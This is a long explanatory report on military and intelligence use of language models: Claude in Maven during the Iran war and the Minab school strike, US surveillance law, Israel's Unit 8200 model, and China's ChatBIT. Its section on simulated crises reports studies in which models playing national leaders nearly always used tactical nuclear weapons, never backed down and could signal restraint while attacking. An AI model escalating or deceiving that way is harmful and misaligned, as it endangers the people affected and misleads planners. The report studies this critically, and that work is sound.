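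The military has confirmed the broader use of AI in the Iran war. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said in a video that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data, DefenseScoop reported. American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then. Cooper said the tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. He said at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April that humans were "always in the loop", according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* in The Morung Express.

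Cooper did not mention Claude or language models in these remarks, and his phrase could refer only to image recognition, although this is unlikely. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said in March that his company's products "are integrated with Anthropic", and CSIS found that Anthropic had supplied all of Maven's language-model functions up to then. Marine colonel Arlon Smith said on 20 March that the Marine Corps would not use Claude within Maven because of the department's new guidance (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*). The order to remove Claude allowed 180 days, so Centcom could have kept using it during that time.

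Centcom's use of AI in Iran is therefore confirmed. Its use of Claude there is reported, and what is known about Maven strongly supports those reports. The specific tasks are also reported, but on thinner evidence.

It is also confirmed that Cooper gave his assurance about human decisions, but not that the assurance is true. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and Cooper called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen targets in advance, so the average doesn't show how much attention each target got. But a person can make the final decision and still have too little time or information to notice that something is wrong.

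### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, republished by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described its findings to reporters on condition of anonymity. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, so this report treats the inquiry's conclusions as reported rather than documented.

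The error began years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still classified the site as military. By 2017 the site had walls and separate entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst logged changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the database used in targeting.

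The *New York Times* reported in June that targeting officials had relied on imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown a building that nobody recognised as a school.

The wrong classification then went into Maven with those of many other sites, and Maven recommended Minab as a target for the first day. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which shortened the time for review. Staff had once spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Some Centcom personnel expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir said it "is not responsible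 for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The Minab site also didn't get a review from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, partly because commanders chose not to involve them. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. Bloomberg's reporters say it is unclear whether a review would have saved the school. A team that mapped nearby civilians would have had a fair chance of noticing a playground, but only if it used recent images.

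Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought it looked like an attack on coordinates someone had supplied. Bloomberg's later account supports them on the source of the error, but it weakens the claim that AI had nothing to do with it, because the inquiry found that staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. CSIS had written that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". At Minab, the speed left people less time to find a mistake visible in commercial satellite photographs.

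No public record ties a language model to the strike. "AI" in the officials' account could mean the software that recommends targets, the image recognition, Claude, or all three. Claude might have summarised the site's file and repeated the old classification, or it might equally have had no part in the process. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly adds that the reporting doesn't show that any AI system independently decided to attack a school.

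Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he, too, did not know what role Claude had played, and he called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*. His answer is consistent with evidence from the California lawsuit that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. Amodei also said that the use did not break Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision. He is probably right, since the rules would have allowed Claude to help put the school on the list as long as an officer approved it.

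After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. The source didn't say what kind of software they use, though a language model would suit the task well because it can read an analyst's old remarks in whatever system holds them.

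United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, identified the school as a target and whether a human had checked. Officials say the Pentagon's report has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold it until after the midterm elections, though the Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. The Pentagon appears not to have released it by early December. Both houses of Congress have drafted language to force its release, and a full report might settle whether anyone used Claude on the Minab file.

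### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Iran war also involved new autonomous weapons, as a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion noted. These usually use different technology from language models, though public debate often treats the two as one subject. An autonomous drone needs software small and fast enough to run on board, which mostly means navigation and image recognition. A frontier language model runs on racks of chips in a data centre and takes seconds or longer to answer. The two can work together, as in the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, but a different program steers the drones to their targets.

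Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Military Times that onboard automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It does not ban these weapons, but it requires the "appropriate" human judgment that came up over OpenAI's contract, as well as realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some types don't need this approval, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of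 defense can also waive it when the military need is urgent.

The directive's term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. Human judgment might mean switching on and watching a system that shoots down missiles, but it would presumably mean much more for a drone that finds and attacks people in a town. The directive doesn't specify how much more, and it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

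Maven falls largely outside this policy because it recommends targets to people, as do the Israeli systems used in Gaza, and a person orders each strike. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates an officer has approved isn't autonomous under the directive either. The special approval process is meant for weapons that pick their own targets, rather than software that presents staff with a thousand targets on the first day of a war. The Minab strike could therefore have gone ahead without anyone having to seek approval under Directive 3000.09. Other rules still apply, including the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to verify their targets.

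### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't observe how the military uses language models on secret networks, so some have put commercial models in charge of imaginary countries. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, published one of the most detailed experiments, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns.

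On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. These didn't have to match, so a model could signal restraint while attacking. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced the violence for a while. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. Deadlines also affected the models' behavior. GPT-5.2 in particular was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive as a deadline approached.

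Earlier work had suggested the same. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), tested five models that are now long out of date. In each game, one model ran eight imaginary countries that interacted for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the safety training that commercial models receive.

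These results are weak evidence of what happened in Venezuela or Iran. The models in the games had the powers of a head of state, while Claude in Maven answers questions for staff, and their commanders make the decisions. The models' only information about the situation came from the researchers' text, and a bad choice would kill nobody. A model may well treat such a prompt as a story or a strategy game in which using nuclear weapons is one of the moves. The list of actions and the rule for deciding a winner can also bias the results, and 21 games are too few to separate the effect of each scenario from differences between the models. Neither experiment used Claude Gov or any other military version, which might be more or less cautious than the commercial version.

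The games are more relevant to simulating battle scenarios, one of the uses the *Wall Street Journal* reported. If planners ask a language model to play Iran's leaders, and the model almost never backs down, they may conclude that the real leaders won't either and plan for a longer or more violent war than they need to. Payne thinks models could be useful for this kind of analysis, but only after researchers have compared their choices with how people behave in a crisis. No public record shows whether Centcom made that comparison before using Claude to simulate battles.

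## Intelligence agencies and the surveillance of citizens

Much of the work that news outlets attributed to Claude in the Iran war, such as reading reports and answering questions about them, is ordinary intelligence analysis. Officials have confirmed that analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies use language models, but have rarely named the models or described a real case. Language models could do the same work just as well with records about Americans, and most of the law governing such records is older than the technology.

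### What the agencies have confirmed

The best-known early tool is Osiris, a chatbot the CIA developed for open-source material, meaning information that is public or for sale. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it, and that it could write annotated summaries. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer at the time, thought such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. Osiris was unusual mainly because the CIA discussed it publicly, while most of the agencies' other experiments were secret.

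The agencies needed a model with no internet connection for classified files. According to a Microsoft executive cited in Fortune (2024), the company built one that spring by putting a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on an isolated cloud for US intelligence. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the agencies have moved on to other models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists as undisputed that intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024.

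Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said in June 2025 that a chatbot was available across all the agencies and that AI applications in top secret clouds had been "a game changer", according to ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025). She also wanted the government to buy technology wherever possible instead of building its own. A year later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. Like the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, both statements imply that the government's AI lags behind the companies' AI.

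In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into analysts' software, where they would draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, which seems to refer to Anthropic and its ban on mass domestic surveillance, though he didn't name the company.

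Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes a stronger claim than Defense One, which reported only that AI generated the report. Neither outlet described the report's subject or readers. It could have been a digest of foreign newspapers or an assessment of China's navy, and these would show very different levels of trust in the technology.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, was circulating automated products before Ellis spoke. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it put "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on products that no human had touched. The label also shows whether software analysed the image or only distributed the result. The agency wouldn't release the label's full text, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated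 intel, director says*. Much of this automation is probably image recognition, since the NGA runs the part of Maven that analyses pictures. The NGA also announced on its website that it was preparing to give generative AI to analysts, managers and support staff because it receives more data than people can process.

In May 2026, Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, promised a plan to make the NGA an "AI first organization". Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) quotes her as saying that humans would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". The agency itself presumably determines which decisions fall into that category.

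The National Security Agency (NSA) has disclosed less than the CIA or the NGA. In 2023 its director said it used AI mainly in signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, according to Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says* (2023), though "AI" there could mean much older software. In August 2026 the deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," but didn't say which ones the agency already used, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). That article also relayed a *New York Times* report that the NSA was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos.

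### From raw recordings to a report

Suppose an agency has intercepted 5,000 phone calls in Persian and wants to know whether anyone mentioned moving a missile unit. Software first transcribes and translates the calls. A model can then sort them by how relevant they look, so an analyst starts with the 50 most promising. Ewbank (2024), a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, lists transcription, translation and this kind of sorting among the CIA's uses of AI.

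The analyst can then ask questions about the collection in plain English. A typical system searches for passages close in meaning to the question, even if the wording is different, so a question about missiles could turn up a call that mentions only "the long trucks". The system gives those passages to the model, which writes a summary and cites the calls it drew on.

The last step is linking, which means working out whether the "Reza" in one call is the man in a travel record or a bank transfer. Of all these tasks, it has the weakest evidence of present use. David Imbordino, who runs the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that AI could help analysts evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) presents this as something analysts will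 probably do in the near future.

Mistakes can pass from one step to the next. If the translation drops the word "not", the summary will state the opposite of what the caller said. If the model confuses two men called Reza, it will attribute one man's bank account and travel history to the other. An analyst can catch either mistake by checking the original recording.

Officials give figures for speed but not for accuracy. Gabbard said that combing through 10,000 hours of media used to take eight people 48 hours and now takes one person an hour. Even if all eight worked the full 48 hours, each got through about 26 hours of material per hour, so they must have been skimming or searching rather than playing all of it. The time saving may be real, but her figures don't show how much either method missed.

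Gabbard also said that AI had sped up the release of files on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and his brother Robert, partly by looking for details that might be sensitive for living relatives. The Kennedy files published in March 2025 exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, many of them still alive. It isn't clear whether AI had checked those pages.

### What agencies may collect and what they may buy

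American law mostly regulates how an agency gets information. The best-known power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The NSA's director told Congress that it lets the agency collect foreign intelligence on non-Americans abroad who use American communications infrastructure (Rudd, 2026, *Opening Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). The NSA doesn't need a separate warrant for each target.

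The NSA may not target an American this way, but it still picks up Americans' messages. If a target in Istanbul emails a cousin in Ohio, the NSA also gets the cousin's replies. This incidental collection is lawful, and those who approve the programme know it will happen. Privacy rules limit how agencies keep and share the cousin's messages, but in some circumstances agencies may search the stored messages for an American's name without a warrant. A proposal to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote in April 2024. Executive Order 12333 governs much of the collection that falls outside the act, and it has its own restrictions on gathering information about Americans.

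Agencies can avoid many of these rules by buying data. Data brokers collect records of phone locations, web browsing and purchases, often from apps and advertisers, and sell them to almost anyone. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's past locations. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read this ruling as requiring a warrant for data it buys. In a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the NSA acknowledged buying records of internet traffic, including some entirely domestic traffic. These records show which computers connected to each other but not what anyone wrote.

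In a report declassified in 2023, a panel of advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that commercially available data can expose intimate details of people's lives, and that buyers can often identify the people in supposedly anonymous records. Since 2024 the intelligence agencies have had a common policy that requires extra safeguards for sensitive purchased data, but not a warrant.

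In her July letter to Hegseth, Warren writes that intelligence agencies call the Pentagon's purchases of commercial datasets "incidental collection", which blurs the difference between buying data and collecting Americans' messages under Section 702. The two practices need different remedies. Requiring a warrant to search Section 702 messages would protect the Americans whose messages were collected but wouldn't affect purchases, and banning purchases wouldn't protect those messages.

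### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants to know who attended a peaceful demonstration outside a military base. It has bought location records that identify phones by advertising number but not by owner, and browsing histories that include the same numbers. It also has public property records.

The location records show 10,000 phones at the demonstration. For each one, an analyst can find the address where it is kept overnight, look up who owns the house, and pull the phone's browsing history. If this takes an hour per phone, the whole crowd takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. No agency is likely to put that much work into a peaceful crowd without a very good reason.

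A language model that can use search tools might finish this work overnight. An official could then ask which of the protesters work for the government, or which have been reading about a particular illness. If the agency could also search its Section 702 messages, the official could ask who had written to a foreign target. The agency would already have had all of these records, but not enough staff to put them together.

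The result would also contain many mistakes. If each of the three links (phone to address, address to owner, owner to browsing history) is right 95% of the time, all three are right about 86% of the time. Around 1,400 of the 10,000 profiles would contain an error, such as attributing a tenant's politics to the landlord.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gives this ability to assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of someone's life as his reason for a contractual ban. He exaggerates the novelty a little. Ordinary databases have matched records for decades, and when the numbers match exactly, as they mostly do in this example, an agency doesn't need a language model. Models help more when the records are messy, such as social media posts, misspelled names or emails in several languages. They also let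 an official ask for the list in a sentence instead of waiting for a programmer.

Language models mainly make surveillance cheaper, but its cost was a large part of what protected people. A rule that lets an agency buy records about millions of Americans is much less worrying when the agency can examine only a few hundred of them closely. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court gave weight to how cheap and easy phone tracking had become, and a later court could apply the same reasoning to purchased records that a model has combined.

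US agencies have confirmed that they buy data about Americans and that they have language models. No public document shows an agency using the models on that data to profile Americans, so any claim that one has done so is an inference.

### Is mass surveillance already unlawful?

The government says that mass surveillance of Americans is already unlawful and that it doesn't intend to carry it out. In February, the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in it. NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes the head of each agency accountable. Kosiba said a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of models complies with the law.

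These assurances are backed by agency lawyers, inspectors general and, for Section 702, a special court. An analyst who profiled a crowd out of curiosity would almost certainly be breaking internal rules. But a rule against unlawful surveillance doesn't restrict surveillance that the law permits, and neither does checking each search against the law.

The legal journalist Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, notes that "mass surveillance" isn't a term in American surveillance law. Some of it is plainly legal, such as filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon and matching their faces against pictures of known terrorists. Other kinds would be "wildly illegal", such as targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants. The Pentagon was already asking only for lawful uses, so Wittes concludes that Anthropic's ban must have been aimed at surveillance the law permits. If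 he is right, the two sides were partly arguing about different things, since the Pentagon could honestly say it had no interest in illegal surveillance while Anthropic worried about the legal kind.

Warren argues that any standard allowing all lawful uses "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties. She asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon buys location data in bulk, whether it uses AI to choose Americans as surveillance targets, and whether the new contracts allow incidental surveillance. A "no" to the second question would be more reassuring than a promise to obey the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for stronger privacy protection, is harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

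Wittes supports Anthropic's lawsuit but would change the company's ban. He would forbid Claude to help covertly acquire bulk data on Americans, even where that is legal, but let it analyse data the government already holds lawfully. This would still allow the search for the protesters, because the agency in that example already had all its records. But Wittes has a good reason for the exception, because a ban on analysing large sets of data about Americans could stop a model from tracking a disease or working out how many Americans live near a place the military is considering bombing.

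A better rule might forbid agencies from profiling identifiable Americans without a warrant but allow statistical work. OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract partly does this by banning the deliberate tracking of Americans through purchased data. But the ban covers only one company's contract with one customer, and the Pentagon can buy models from other companies. Only Congress can make such a rule apply to every agency and every model.

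### Why so little is public

Most intelligence spending is classified. The director of national intelligence publishes one total each year for the main intelligence budget, and the Pentagon does the same for military intelligence. Neither breaks the total down, so an outsider can't tell how much the CIA spends on language models.

Civilian agencies have to publish lists of how they use AI. The current rules, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, exempt the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, so there is no public list of the CIA's 300 AI projects.

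President Biden tried to fill part of this gap on 24 October 2024 with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It came with a public set of detailed rules, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which banned agencies from using AI to profile or track people "based solely on their exercise of rights" under the Constitution. The word "solely" left agencies a good deal of room, since the ban would have covered the search for the protesters only if the agency could not point to another reason, such as the safety of the base.

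The framework also banned intelligence reports based only on AI output unless they carried a clear warning. The NGA's label appears to provide one. Some uses were classed as "high-impact", including labelling someone a suspected terrorist. For these, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators not to rely on it too much, though they could obtain waivers. They also had to keep an inventory of high-impact uses, as FedScoop reported at the time, and publish any new categories they added to the banned or high-impact lists.

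None of this appears to be in force any more. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The surveillance statutes and the Constitution still apply, because a president can't repeal them by memorandum. Trump ordered officials to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, with a classified annex, within 90 days (by 3 September). It isn't publicly known whether they finished either document. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex, but its list of banned uses was public. NSPM-11 has no comparable list, and it doesn't require agencies to tell readers when AI alone wrote an intelligence report.

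## Israel, China and Europe

The American evidence comes largely from courts, contracts and officials speaking on the record. Israel's comes from leaked company files and from intelligence officers who talked to journalists. The evidence for China is mostly research papers and purchasing notices published online, and for Europe there is little beyond press releases. Leaks may describe what a unit really does, but outsiders can rarely check them. Anyone can check a purchasing notice, but it shows only what an army asked for, which the army may never have received.

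### A model trained on intercepted conversations

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In March 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was building its own large language model and training it on Palestinians' phone calls and messages. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, in +972, cites three unnamed Israeli security sources who knew of the work. +972 is a strong critic of Israel's occupation, but its story also draws on a 2024 lecture in Tel Aviv, in which an intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, introduced himself as the project's leader and said the team was collecting all the Arabic data the state had ever had. The lecture confirms that the project exists, but most of the details come only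 from the press reports.

Sayedoff said the army set up a team soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its members imagined AI agents that would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict who the next terrorist would be. They made little progress, partly because OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an offline system. In addition, the models then available could handle formal Arabic, which is used in newspapers and official letters, but not the dialects people speak on the phone.

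After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the unit gained specialists it had lacked by calling up reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees worked on the project during their reserve duty. Google said its employees' reserve duty had nothing to do with the company.

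This model is unusual because of its training data. Very little spoken Arabic exists online in written form, so a company like OpenAI would have trouble collecting it. One source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say they are waiting outside the school. A model can learn how people talk from a call that an analyst would ignore, so the unit has a use for the conversations of people it doesn't suspect of anything.

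One source put the training text at 100 billion words, gathered "in part" through surveillance. That is hard to reconcile with the "millions" of conversations the investigation describes. A three-minute call contains perhaps 450 words, so 100 billion words would take more than 200 million calls. Either the unit used far more conversations than "millions" suggests, or much of the text came from somewhere else. The total is also modest for a general-purpose model. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Unit 8200 may have started from an existing model and taught it spoken Arabic, which would take much less computing than training one from scratch, but the published accounts don't settle this.

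It isn't clear whether the army ever used the model. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the journalists couldn't establish how the army would use it.

The same sources said that the army was already using smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them by subject. According to two sources, the army also uses such models to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that looks for words suggesting "troublemaking", and said the army had tried to predict who might throw stones during a raid. The sources describe something fairly close to the hypothetical American example of a protest crowd profiled overnight, but in the West Bank, under military rule and with few of the legal limits that protect Americans.

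Goshen warned of hallucinations, but intelligence sources were more worried about the number of arrests. Commanders who once relied on Unit 8200's language centres for material can now read raw intelligence in Hebrew and choose suspects from a growing list. The army can hold a Palestinian in administrative detention without charge for six months at a time, on undisclosed evidence, and several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough. A more accurate model wouldn't solve this problem, because it might correctly find that someone had spoken angrily about soldiers, and an officer might then detain that person for it.

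The army declined to answer specific questions. It said only that professionals lead a "rigorous process" to make intelligence as accurate as possible.

People sometimes confuse these models with Lavender, a program the army used in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, but nothing in +972's account suggests that Lavender was a language model. According to +972, the program looked for traits it had learned to associate with membership in a militant group, and the army knew that about 10% of its results were wrong.

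### Renting AI from Microsoft and OpenAI

While Unit 8200 was building its own model, the army was buying a great deal of commercial AI. The Associated Press investigation *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) drew on internal company data and interviews with current and former Israeli officials. It found that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data the army stored with Microsoft doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

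The figure of 200 is hard to interpret because the investigation didn't give the starting level. If the army had hardly used these services before the war, even moderate use would look enormous. The figure also combines several kinds of software. The army relied heavily on transcription and translation tools as well as on OpenAI's models, and the records don't show which OpenAI models it used.

An Israeli intelligence officer described how the army puts intercepted calls and messages on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which transcribes and translates them. The officer could then search huge amounts of text for patterns, such as two people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the army's own targeting systems to work out a location. In this account, commercial AI helped provide the information available to the targeting system and its users, but didn't choose the target.

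It could also mislead them. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke. The Israeli army requires an Arabic speaker to check translations, but one officer said he had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. The army told the Associated Press that its AI tools produce more targets faster, though "not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped it reduce civilian casualties. It published no error rates that would help anyone compare the two claims.

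OpenAI told the reporters that it had no partnership with the Israeli army. That may be strictly true, because the army bought access through Microsoft. But OpenAI's refusal to work directly with Unit 8200 didn't stop the army from using the company's models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the findings the first confirmation that commercial AI models are being used directly in warfare. The reporting supports her claim if "directly" includes intelligence work that leads to strikes.

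### Microsoft's withdrawal

In August 2025 the same three outlets published a second investigation, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Microsoft's engineers helped Unit 8200 build a separate area of Azure after the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. Unit 8200 had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and Azure allowed it to keep those of millions of people. Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour", and three of them said officers had used the collection to plan air strikes in Gaza.

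The reported size of the collection varies. The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft was holding 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, equal to about 200 million hours of audio. But the reporters couldn't tell how much of it was Unit 8200's, since dozens of Israeli units bought cloud services from the company. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the figure at up to 8,000 terabytes, which may cover only the surveillance collection, while the larger figure may cover everything the army kept there.

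Microsoft had already reviewed the army's use of its products. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also admitted that it couldn't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or anything in government clouds that other companies run, which makes the finding much weaker than it sounds.

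The second review, which Microsoft ordered after the August report, had a different result. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence for "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025). Smith said the company had disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit in the ministry. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

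Microsoft's investigators read the company's own accounts, internal documents and messages, but never opened the customer's files. They could see that the ministry was paying for storage and AI, but not that the files contained phone calls. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information Microsoft couldn't get. The withdrawal, the storage and the use of AI services are confirmed. The contents of the files are still only reported, though Microsoft probably wouldn't have cut off an important customer unless it found the reports credible.

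The Israeli army's denial is hard to accept as stated. After the August report, it told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. Seven weeks later, Microsoft confirmed that the defence ministry had been using its storage and AI. The army may have meant that Microsoft's staff didn't handle the data, but few people would read its statement that way.

The practical effect was limited. Sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 was moving the data out of the Netherlands soon after the August report, perhaps to Amazon's cloud. Neither the army nor Amazon commented. No Azure for Apartheid, a protest group of Microsoft workers, complained that the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft doesn't really dispute this. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms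 that the company still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation, and promises to review national security contracts more carefully before signing them.

In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that European laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to court orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft later restricted services without a court order, under its own terms of service, after journalists published a story and employees and investors put pressure on the company.

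### What the Israeli army shows in public

The army is fairly open about some less sensitive tools. Wullman's *Like ChatGPT, only secret* describes Genie, a chatbot on the army's closed network. A commander can ask, for example, which unit first raided a particular hospital, and Genie searches the army's operational records and answers with references. The army built it from openly downloadable models, and the developers can restrict its answers to approved sources. They called it a trial version that commanders shouldn't yet fully trust for decisions.

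Officials are vaguer about operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (March 2026) cites unnamed Israeli officials who described a new, classified AI platform that searches hacked camera footage, payment records and communications to help locate Iran's leaders. Israel killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war, and by the army's count it had killed more than 250 other senior officials by late March. The Israeli officials credited informants and years of hacking as well as the platform. They didn't say whether it contains a language model. A language model could help search the communications, but other software would be better suited to the camera footage.

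In Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior officer said during the same war that AI agents were already working in some undisclosed systems. He also said that the army was still advancing with help from "other major international companies" after Microsoft's withdrawal. Arutz Sheva's Hebrew article *מהתרעה על טילים ועד תכנון תקיפות* reports that the army presented its uses of AI to commanders at a forum in Beersheba. These included warning of missile launches, processing intelligence and planning strikes faster. The army didn't distinguish language models from other kinds of AI, so its account confirms that AI helps plan strikes but doesn't show what role, if any, language models play.

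### ChatBIT

China has had no comparable leak, and its best-known case comes from a published paper. In June 2024, six researchers from three institutions described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2024). The researchers built ChatBIT on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single powerful chip.

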